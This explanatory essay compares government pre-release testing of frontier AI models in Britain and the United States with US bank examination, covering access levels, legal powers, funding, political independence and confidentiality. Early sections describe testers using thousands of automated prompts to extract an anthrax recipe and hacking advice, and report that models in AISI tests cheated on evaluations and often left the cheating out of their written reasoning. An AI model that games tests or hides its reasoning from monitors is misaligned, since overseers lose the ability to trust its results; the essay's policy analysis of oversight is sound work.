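# Government access to frontier AI models before release: what bank supervision shows about keeping it independent

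## What pre-deployment access is, and why bank supervision is the comparison

Pre-deployment access is an outside body's access to an AI model before the developer releases it. Governments seek it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to learn how such a model could help a hacker or a terrorist, and how well the developer's protections hold, while there is still time to make changes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work in Britain, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI since autumn 2026) does it in the United States. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still-unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre.

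Bank examiners have done a similar job for much longer. They read a private firm's confidential records, tell its managers what to fix and say little in public. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) traces the practice in the United States to state governments in the early 1800s and, at the federal level, to the National Banking Act of 1863. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former member of the Federal Reserve's board, comes close to concluding that bank supervision is not fit for purpose.

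State testing of AI models dates only from 2023. In October of that year, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the British institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. An American executive order created a counterpart, which later became CAISI. The British institute, the AI Security Institute, says it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, later that year.

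### What a tester does with an unreleased model

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four specialists in a London office trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

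That is a test of safeguards. Testers also measure capability, meaning what the model could do without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods. The cheapest is to ask the model a large set of questions and have a second AI model mark the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Agent tests come next, giving the model software tools and a job to finish, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Subject specialists may also probe the model by hand. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search.

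The institute planned to start with automated tests and add more laborious ones if something looked worrying. The automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and a full study could take several weeks. Because testing time is short, the staff design the experiments and draft the report's structure before the model arrives.

Testers often get too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. In their view, testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems and usually have no time to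 build new tests or rerun failed ones.

### Levels of access

Time matters less if the tester can see very little. Researchers describe levels of access with terms from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines for AI. With black-box access, a tester puts questions to the system and studies the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

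With the minimum level of access, a tester can only query the finished product on the same terms as a customer. This is enough to discover what a determined customer could extract, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered.

Testing a version with safeguards reduced or removed solves that problem. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the separate filters that screen questions and answers. The tester then learns roughly the worst that could happen if the protections failed and, by comparing versions, how much of the product's safety depends on them. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI such models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes models ranging from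 unprotected to fully protected. Government testers developed attacks on the unprotected model and refined them against each added layer of safeguards. One of the resulting attacks led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the flaw it exposed.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it can sometimes tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back. But a transcript that shows no cheating is only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, models that cheated often left the cheating out of their written reasoning.

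Developers can also give testers access beyond the model's text, to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Even partial access helps, because a tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can detect a rare and dangerous answer without asking the same question ten thousand times. With full access, the tester can watch the model's internal activity and retrain the model to bring out a hidden skill. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that questions and answers had missed. Full access also carries the greatest risk to the developer, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. One compromise is to let testers run whatever analysis they like on the developer's own servers but prevent them from copying the weights.

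Testers who see internal documents and talk to staff learn about the company as well as the model. They can see what the company's own tests found, which weaknesses it already knows about, and whether people follow the procedures it advertises. Anthropic says it gave government testers details of its safeguard design, a record of known vulnerabilities and, at critical times, daily contact with its staff. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave AISI internal policy guidance and access to its internal safety monitors. All of this material concerns safeguards, and The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

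Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study of private evaluators, lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and stolen login credentials. Still, the developer being tested chooses the level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside access in practice depends on the developer's discretion, and that access to internals and internal documents is rare.

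### Supervision, regulation, licensing and audit

A bank cannot choose what its examiner sees in this way because of the nature of supervision, which differs from regulation, licensing and auditing. Regulation means writing general rules, such as the minimum capital that every bank of a certain size must hold. Licensing means deciding who may enter the business; an American bank's licence is its charter. An audit is a limited check of a firm's records or conduct against a standard, and it ends when the auditor signs a report.

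Supervision is the continuing inspection and correction of individual firms. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces it to strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on the findings. That discretion distinguishes supervision from enforcing rules. An examiner who finds a bank growing recklessly can press for a change even if the bank has broken no regulation. Tarullo notes that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but that banks usually comply because supervisors can turn to legal remedies if they don't.

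The government testing that developers have agreed to has part of the first element of this definition and little of the second. AISI has no regulatory power, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. Pre-release tests also examine a product, whereas a bank supervisor examines a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, which would bring the law closer to bank supervision.

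### Five questions to ask of any examiner

What an examiner's access is worth depends on its terms. One can put the same five questions to a bank examiner and an AI tester:

1. What is the legal footing? Access may rest on a statute, an executive order, a contract or plain goodwill, and goodwill can end in an afternoon.
2. Who may see what the examiner finds? Confidentiality makes firms more candid. It also hides a lenient examiner from everyone who might complain.
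3. Can the firm refuse? It might turn the examiner away altogether, or agree and then hold back the one document that matters.
4. What happens to a finding, meaning a deficiency or risk that the examiner records and reports to the firm? Somebody has to answer it, and somebody has to check the repair.
5. What does the finding do to the firm's decisions? For an AI developer the one that counts is the release decision: whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available.

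### Independence in two directions

An examiner can be too close to the firm. Regulatory capture occurs when a supervisor serves the interests of the firms it supervises instead of the public's. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, separates "material" capture from "cultural" capture. Material capture works through incentives such as the prospect of a better-paid job at the firm. Cultural capture can happen without such incentives, because examiners who spend their days with clever and prestigious people begin to see things their way.

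AISI is exposed to both. Its staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed a direct conflict of interest at considerable personal cost, but a government cannot staff a whole institute by assuming everyone will do the same.

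The other kind of independence is political, meaning that examiners can reach and report findings without direction from elected leaders or their staff. Two episodes from 2026 show how little of it AI testers can count on. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that a new CAISI director, Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days. In October the Trump administration dropped an earlier request that American developers keep unreleased models from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report. Neither episode shows anyone altering a test result, but a government can influence testing without doing so if it can remove the director or stop the supply of models.

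Bank supervisors face the same pressure. Tarullo describes the current agency heads as favouring a light touch and cutting supervisory resources. But insulating examiners from politicians has a drawback, because politicians are among the few people placed to notice that an agency has grown too friendly with the firms it supervises.

### Why banks, and where the comparison strains

Banks resemble AI developers in ways that make it hard to keep supervision independent. Much of the important information is secret. An investor can see from a bank's balance sheet what share of its assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank made them. Similarly, the public can use a chatbot only with its safeguards on. The experts able to judge the secret information are people the firm would gladly hire. Outsiders also bear much of the harm from a mistake. When a large bank fails, the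 losses spread to other banks and to borrowers who had no dealings with it, and its shareholders have little reason to consider those losses in advance. An AI developer likewise has little reason to consider the harm to a hospital if its model helps someone attack the hospital's computers.

Both industries also have a manageable number of leading firms to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number of frontier AI companies in the United States at three to six.

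The comparison is weaker on timing. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners meet managers throughout the year. Testing of AI models is concentrated in the weeks before release. Developers may still be changing the model then, so customers may get a slightly different version from the one tested. A powerful model can also be dangerous months before release, because the company can use it for its own research and someone can steal it. AISI and CAISI also test models after release, and Anthropic describes its work with them as ongoing. This makes the contrast with banking less stark than the phrase "pre-deployment" suggests, though the release still sets the timetable.

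A bigger difference is that the government has more leverage over banks. A bank needs a charter to operate, and it relies on federal deposit insurance and the option of borrowing from the Federal Reserve. The government can withhold these privileges. Deposit insurance also gives it a reason to supervise banks closely, since insured depositors have little reason to worry about the risks their bank takes. AI developers don't depend on any equivalent privilege. Wills proposes creating one by law, by banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Without a similar privilege to withhold, AI testers can use bank examiners' methods but lack the authority that makes banks respond to them.

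Another difference is that finance has agreed yardsticks, such as capital ratios, while AI has no consensus on how to measure a model's safety. In 2024 AISI judged the science "too nascent" for an outside test to certify a system as safe, and in July 2026 it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes it harder to take their scores at face value. The gap is narrower than it looks, though. Tarullo points out that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an inspector can measure factory smoke, so bank rules rely on substitutes such as capital, and examiners judge what the substitutes miss.

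The LessWrong essay concludes that immature measures strengthen the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. That seems right, but flexibility also has a drawback. Without an accepted measure, there is little basis for a developer to contest an unfair finding or for the public to contest a lenient one.

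## United States bank examination: the right to enter, ask and compel

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the remaining insured state banks. Congress gave all three the power to demand information from a bank without its agreement.

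### What the statutes allow

The oldest of these powers is in section 481 of the U.S. Code's banking title, and its wording has changed little since the 1860s. An examiner of a national bank may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The examiner doesn't need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The examiner may also examine the bank's affiliates as far as necessary to show how they affect the bank, which makes it harder to hide a bad business in a sister company.

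Section 481 lets the Comptroller, who heads the OCC, decide how often to examine banks. Section 1820(d) requires a full, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. This requirement binds the agencies as well as the banks, so an administration that dislikes bank examination can cut the staff but cannot lawfully stop the examinations unless Congress changes the law.

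If a bank or a witness won't cooperate, section 1820(c) lets the agencies take sworn testimony and use the powers in section 1818(n), which include issuing subpoenas (formal orders to testify or produce documents). An agency can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and anyone who wilfully defies one risks up to a year in prison.

Obstruction is a more serious crime. Section 1517 of the criminal code sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who "corruptly" obstructs a federal bank examination. "Corruptly" implies an improper purpose, so a bank that openly disputes a request is not committing this crime. In 1999, officials of the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, had truckloads of records buried in a trench on a ranch during an examination. A jury convicted two of them of obstruction the following year.

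### Why examiners rarely need a subpoena

Examiners seldom have to compel an operating bank to cooperate, because refusing would harm the bank far more than complying. Under section 1821, refusing to let an examiner inspect the books is itself a ground for putting the bank into receivership, and the bank can challenge the closure in court only afterwards. If an affiliate refuses an examination, the bank can lose its charter under section 481.

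The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance after a hearing if the bank breaks the law or operates unsafely. Existing deposits then stay insured for six months to two years, which gives depositors time to move their money.

Matters rarely get that far. A bank needs its supervisors' approval to merge with another bank or open a branch, so managers who expect to seek approval soon have good reason to answer questions. Subpoenas are more useful against people with no charter to lose, such as former employees and outside firms.

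### Documents the bank could withhold from others

Banks even give examiners documents covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client keep legal advice confidential. Most courts hold that sharing such a document with the government normally waives the privilege "as to the world at large", in the words of a 2012 appeals court decision that the law firm K&L Gates cites. Anyone suing the company could then demand it.

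Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had given privileged papers to a Defense Department auditor and argued that it had no choice. The court said MIT had chosen voluntarily, even if it made that choice when it became a defence contractor.

Congress exempted banks from this rule in 2006. Under section 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that the exemption is meant to spare banks from choosing between disclosing material to the regulator and protecting it in court. The exemption covers only the agencies it names. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)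 in 2010, it left the bureau off the list and had to amend the law two years later to reassure the banks.

It is less clear whether a bank *must* hand over privileged documents. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* argues that bank regulators can fully interview a bank's lawyers and examine their records, whereas privilege usually limits what securities regulators and prosecutors can ask. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposing view. Supporters of that view point out that people speak frankly to lawyers only if they expect confidentiality. Mondaq notes that the OCC's own rules for enforcement cases also exempt privileged documents from disclosure.

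The objectors seem to have the better reading of section 1828(x), which removes the penalty for disclosure but does not order anyone to disclose. In practice the difference is small, because a bank that risks little by sharing a document has no strong reason to fight its supervisor over it. An AI developer has more to lose, because CAISI is not a banking agency and a developer that volunteered its lawyers' assessment of a model's risks would probably be in MIT's position.

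### One examination from start to finish

According to *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC's handbook for examiners of large and midsize banks, the OCC examines a large bank in parts over the year. One part might cover credit card lending, and the OCC combines them all into the full examination that the law requires.

**Planning.** The OCC assigns an examiner-in-charge to the bank full time and rotates the post periodically, partly to keep the examiner objective. The examiner-in-charge writes a strategy for the year that lists each quarter's work and the staff days and expertise it needs. A deputy comptroller approves the strategy. Examiners discuss the plan with the bank's managers, so the bank usually knows roughly what is coming. For credit cards, the team might look at borrowers' ability to repay, fraud and processing errors, the effect of low introductory interest rates, and what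 the bank tells its customers.

The team then asks for records, and the OCC's handbook for small banks, *Community Bank Supervision*, includes a standard letter for doing so. A request about credit cards would typically cover lending policies, account data, customer complaints and internal audit reports. At an entrance meeting, the examiner-in-charge explains the scope of the work, checks that the right employees will be available and tells managers to expect further requests.

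**On-site work.** Examiners then test whether the bank's controls work as its managers claim, testing more where the risk is greater. They may limit their review of the internal auditors' working papers, but they may not skip it in any cycle. If they doubt the records, they can check them against the underlying loans. In rare cases, and with a deputy comptroller's approval, they contact the bank's customers directly to confirm the records.

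Before presenting significant findings to the bank at the exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge discusses them with OCC superiors. This keeps standards consistent from bank to bank and ensures that the agency will stand behind its examiner. It also lets superiors soften a finding before the bank hears it. At the meeting, the bank's managers can correct mistakes and supply missing information, and the examiners ask them to commit to fixing each deficiency.

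**Report and follow-up.** Examiners record their conclusions in a letter. It may include matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are written findings of problems that management has to correct. The bank responds with a plan that addresses the causes, sets deadlines and names the people responsible.

At least once in each cycle, the OCC sends the board of directors a confidential report on the whole bank, including the bank's ratings. The examiner-in-charge then meets with the board, or with a committee that includes outside directors. The OCC normally tells managers about a problem before it tells the directors, but it can go to the board first if it considers the subject too sensitive.

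After a bank reports a repair, examiners check the paperwork, then test whether the repair works and is likely to last. AI testers also retest safeguards, but a developer's board has no comparable duty to hear from them.

### Who pays the examiners

Bank regulators get their money without an annual vote in Congress. The OCC is funded almost entirely by fees from the banks it supervises, and section 481 lets the Comptroller set the rules for calculating and collecting them. The FDIC relies mainly on insurance premiums. The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from the securities it owns and also charges large bank holding companies for their supervision.

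Because fees fund the OCC, a senator who favours a bank that did badly in an examination cannot retaliate by cutting the examiners' salaries in the next spending bill. The White House also has less control over the OCC's spending, because federal law exempts its fee income from apportionment, the process by which the president's budget office controls when and how agencies spend.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding, which also bypasses Congress's annual vote. But Congress can still change permanent funding by law, and in 2025 it cut the CFPB's maximum funding by almost half.

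The main objection to fees is that they can make an examiner dependent on the banks it examines. American banks can choose their supervisor to some extent by switching charters, and an agency that loses a large bank also loses the fees that bank pays.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks, is the standard cautionary example. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to OTS supervision. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that another savings bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency failed to make the bank fix its lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

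It is hard to know how much of this leniency the fees explain. The Federal Reserve was also lenient before 2008, though it didn't depend on fees from any bank. Graham Steele, a law professor and former Treasury official, writes in *The Uncertain Future of Fed Independence After Trump v. Cook*, published in Notice & Comment, that the Fed showed little independence from the industry or the executive branch in those years.

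Letting banks choose their supervisor probably harmed its independence more than the fees did, because a bank has much less influence over an agency it pays if it cannot leave. Congress seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it kept the OCC's fees but limited the ability of banks under serious enforcement orders to switch charters.

An AI supervisor funded by fees would find it hard not to depend on each leading AI company for a large share of its budget, because there are so few of them to charge. Making the fee compulsory and giving companies no other supervisor to switch to would reduce the problem, but the agency could still face a shortfall if one company failed or left.

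### How far the president controls the regulators

Secure funding does little to protect an agency's independence if the president can dismiss its head. Of the three banking agencies, the OCC has the weakest protection. Its head, the Comptroller, has a five-year term, but the president can end it early by giving reasons to the Senate. The Treasury secretary must also approve the appointment of examiners, though federal law bars the secretary from intervening in individual cases before the Comptroller. The FDIC's appointed directors have fixed terms. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

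In February 2025 President Trump moved to bring all three agencies under closer control. His Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), requires independent agencies to send significant new regulations to the White House for review and binds their staff to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. PwC's *Executive orders on agency authority and Fed supervision views* (2025) lists the OCC and the FDIC among the agencies covered. The order also covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, but exempts its monetary policy, chiefly the setting of interest rates.

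Tarullo (2025) calls that division unworkable. A president ultimately enforces such an order by removing officials or threatening to, and the governors who oversee bank supervision also vote on interest rates. Dismissing a governor over supervision therefore also changes who votes on rates, and a president who wanted lower rates could use a supervisory dispute as an excuse for the dismissal.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, one of two cases about removal decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove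 heads of independent regulatory agencies* (Gargano, 2026) lists the FDIC among the agencies directly affected.

The Federal Reserve was the exception. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which no court has yet examined. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four to keep her in office while her case continues and to uphold the governors' protection from dismissal. To dismiss a governor, a president must have a substantial cause and give the governor notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the long history of keeping monetary policy away from politicians, citing the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816.

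Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* points out that this reasoning fits bank supervision badly. If the protection covers only monetary policy, a president can get around it in the way Tarullo describes. If it also covers supervision, it is hard to explain why the FDIC and the OCC, which do much the same supervisory work, have no such protection. The majority addressed this in a footnote, upholding the Federal Reserve with its "existing enforcement authorities" but not promising the same for new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

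So a governor's legal protection probably extends to decisions about supervision, at least for now. But the governors may not use it, and no court ruling can stop an agency from deferring voluntarily. Kevin Warsh, the new chair, said at his confirmation hearing that the Federal Reserve's independence does not extend to bank regulation and supervision. Steele argues that the Fed has already given up much of its independence in this area to the Treasury.

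Some would not regret that. Another essay on Notice & Comment describes bank supervision as "inherently political", because it affects who gets credit and how much power banks have, and mentions earlier fears that the government would be too deferential to banks. This is a fair argument for letting elected leaders set general policy, but a much weaker one for letting them influence the findings on a particular bank, where favouritism is easiest to hide.

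The law on dismissing examiners is also unsettled. The Court left open whether a president may directly dismiss "inferior officers", meaning officials who work under an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect civil service job protections. If courts weaken those protections, examiners could lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding even if their agency's head supported it.

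Congress would face the same limits if it created an AI supervisor with the power to issue rules or punish companies. It probably could not protect the supervisor's leaders from dismissal, and the footnote in *Cook* makes it doubtful that placing the supervisor inside the Federal Reserve would help. Congress could still fund the supervisor through fees and require examinations on a fixed schedule. The Congressional Research Service also suggests voting rules for commissions, such as a supermajority that would require support from a member of the minority party. This would make it harder for a president's appointees to drop a case on their own, although bringing a case would also become harder.

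## Confidential supervisory information: what examiners and banks may not disclose

Examiners can demand almost any record a bank holds, but neither they nor the bank may publish most of what comes out of an examination. American law calls this material confidential supervisory information, and it includes examination reports, ratings, letters between a bank and its supervisor, and the supervisor's internal memos. A bank that receives a matter requiring attention generally may not tell a reporter or its shareholders about it. Under 2013 guidance in Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, it also could not tell the company insuring its directors against lawsuits.

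### What the rules cover

The OCC's rules on confidential supervisory information are in part 4 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Reserve's are in part 261 and the FDIC's are in part 309. The Federal Reserve defines the term to include nonpublic information that it created or obtained for supervision, investigation or enforcement, and anything derived from that information. If a director's notes summarise an examiner's criticism, for example, the notes are confidential too.

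A bank keeps control of its own files when it gives examiners a copy. In a proposal to rewrite its rules, the OCC (2026) uses the example of a business plan. The bank may still share the version on its own computer, but the OCC's copy is confidential.

Examination reports belong to the agency even when the bank has a copy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, supervisory information "remains the property of the Board" of the Federal Reserve. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, trace such ownership claims to at least 1943 and suspect they are older. Examiners originally wrote the reports for their own agencies. Banks did not see them until 1916, and then only in summary.

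Because the supervisory agency owns its ratings, a bank can't publish even a good one. Examiners score banks from 1 (best) to 5 on subjects such as capital and management. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, notes in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* that ratings can affect a bank's insurance premiums and its applications for approval. If strong banks could advertise a 1, depositors would assume that banks that didn't had bad ratings, so the agencies have to keep all ratings secret.

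### Who may share it, and the penalties

A bank may show confidential supervisory information to its own directors, officers and employees. The agencies differ on who else may see it. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) ended the requirement that a bank get approval before sharing it with consultants and contractors, though the Code of Federal Regulations requires the bank to keep a log of what it discloses to service providers. The OCC makes exceptions for lawyers, auditors and some consultants. The FDIC requires prior approval for almost all other disclosures. It acknowledges in *Disclosure of Information* (2026) that its rule is stricter than the other agencies' and that it routinely approves many of the requests.

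Supervisors may share confidential supervisory information with one another. Gannon and colleagues note that the Treasury secretary has no automatic access to it, which gives examiners some political independence because it is harder to interfere with findings without seeing them.

Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority face up to a year in prison and must be dismissed. A separate law penalises examiners who reveal the names of a bank's borrowers. For banks and their staff, the agencies have relied on a general law against stealing government property. An OCC table of criminal penalties lists a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less.

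That threat now looks weak. The OCC first made it in 1974, without explanation, according to Gannon and colleagues. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that federal fraud law protects only the government's rights as a property owner, not its power as a regulator. Prosecutors have since accepted that confidential government information usually counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency holding it. They also moved to dismiss a case against an FDIC employee who had copied banks' plans for their own orderly closure, after the district court found that the agency had lost only the thumb drives.

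Agencies can still use their civil powers. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a cease-and-desist order that the Federal Reserve issued against a former bank employee who had apparently disclosed an examination report.

### Exemption 8: the shield against public requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 8 covers material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that a financial supervisor prepares or uses. Courts read "related to" broadly, and the exemption covers facts as well as opinions. In the rulings the OCC cites, judges justify the exemption on the grounds that disclosure might cause a run on a bank and that banks cooperate more fully when they expect confidentiality.

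The exemption permits an agency to withhold records but doesn't require it to. Most of the restrictions on disclosure come from the agencies' own rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Reserve may release other exempt records when it considers this in the public interest, but may release supervisory information only through a separate, stricter procedure.

The secrecy also continues after a bank closes. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, writes in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (2019) that agency lawyers refused to give him and other scholars some records more than a century old. Agencies had deliberately destroyed other records.

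### The bank examination privilege: the shield in court

Someone suing a bank can ask a judge to order disclosure, and exemption 8 doesn't settle that request. The agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges created. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992). Shareholders suing the bank holding company Fleet/Norstar for fraud had subpoenaed examination reports from the OCC and the Federal Reserve.

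The court accepted that supervisors need some protection. It described supervision as "relatively informal and more or less continuous", in a passage that K&L Gates quotes, and reasoned that banks and examiners must be able to communicate just as freely. An examiner who expected every remark to appear in a lawsuit would write less and be less direct.

But the privilege is qualified. It protects an agency's opinions and recommendations, such as a judgment that a bank's managers don't understand their risks, but not purely factual material, such as the amount of the bank's overdue loans. Many passages mix fact and opinion. In a 1993 case excerpted by the legal site Syfert, the same court required judges to decide "anew in each case" whether parts of a report are factual.

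A judge can also order the release of opinions for good cause. The judge weighs how relevant the documents are, whether other evidence is available, how serious the case is, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future. A shareholder with a serious fraud claim may therefore obtain records that a journalist cannot. In a later order, the D.C. Circuit told a lower court not to rely only on the Federal Reserve's own confidentiality rules to decide whether documents were privileged.

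Only the agency can waive the privilege, so a bank can face conflicting orders from its supervisor and a judge. In 1997 the OCC told a federal appeals court that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to hand over 12 years of examination reports, even for the judge to inspect in private. Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use its regulations to make a bank disobey a court order.

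### The case for secrecy

The oldest argument for keeping examination findings secret is that disclosure could start a bank run. Banks lend out most of the money they take in, so even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors withdraw at once. Publishing a weakness might destroy a bank before it could fix the problem. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special* traces the secret examination to a time when runs and panics were frequent. Federal deposit insurance has since reduced the danger, but it normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so large depositors still have reason to withdraw their money, as they did from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

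The other main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. The OCC argues that without it, banks would hesitate to volunteer information about problems and examiners would hesitate to criticise. Lev Menand, a Columbia law professor, offers a broader defence in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021). He argues that the government has outsourced the creation of money to banks, and that supervisors oversee the managers who do that job. In his view, openness standards designed for arm's-length regulators therefore don't suit supervision, which is an informal, confidential dialogue.

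It is hard to measure how much disclosure would reduce candour. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve has published the results of stress tests, which estimate how individual large banks would fare in a severe recession. The 2009 results appeared during a financial crisis and did not set off a run. That is limited evidence against secrecy, because the Treasury had promised capital to banks that needed it, and an estimate of losses is less personal than a finding that the chief executive is incompetent. Hirtle and Kovner, economists at the New York Fed, conclude that disclosure informs investors but that its effects are difficult to separate from those of other changes in supervision and regulation.

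### The case against it

Secrecy also hides failures from the people they hurt. Conti-Brown argues in his Brookings essay that examiners can know about practices that cheat customers when the customers do not. Investors can't learn what a bank's supervisor thinks of it, although securities law generally relies on companies disclosing important bad news.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging the supervisor. Some critics think the banks have captured their examiners, and others think examiners use their power to pursue political goals. Gannon and colleagues usually disagree with one another on policy, but they agree that secrecy makes it impossible to tell which criticism is right. Bowman sides with the banks and argues that the restrictions can shield abusive supervision. The two criticisms call for opposite changes in how examiners behave, but the same confidential records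 would help to test both.

The lack of precedent is a problem because supervisors have so much discretion. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta treat the choice between fixed rules and official discretion as a basic tension in governing finance. When a court exercises discretion, it publishes its reasons, and later litigants can cite them. A bank that receives a matter requiring attention can't find out whether a rival with the same weakness received one. It can appeal within the agency, but Gannon and colleagues say such appeals are nearly impossible to win.

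Leaks have weakened the arrangement too. Margaret Tahyar, a bank lawyer and one of Gannon's co-authors, testified to the Senate (Tahyar, 2019) that the old balance between secrecy and accountability had become "untenable", citing an increase in leaks of supervisory information. Leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure because the leaker chooses what the public sees.

The critics are more persuasive about old records than about current ones. Fear of a run can justify hiding an operating bank's current rating, but not a report on a bank that closed in 1920. Protecting candour requires longer but not permanent secrecy, because managers may worry about their reputations after they leave. Conti-Brown would preserve all records and release them after a delay, preferably of years rather than decades. The Federal Reserve already publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years.

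### What becomes public anyway

Supervisors must publish final enforcement orders, although they may delay publication if it would seriously threaten a bank's safety. A draft consent order stays secret until both sides have signed it. Publication makes a formal order a sanction in itself, and gives a bank a reason to settle problems while they are still private. As a result, the public sees only the problems supervisors chose to escalate, not those they dropped.

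Agencies also publish one rating, their assessment under the Community Reinvestment Act of how well each bank meets the credit needs of its local communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. Examiners can evidently do their work knowing the public will read a grade, at least when the grade does not measure whether deposits are safe.

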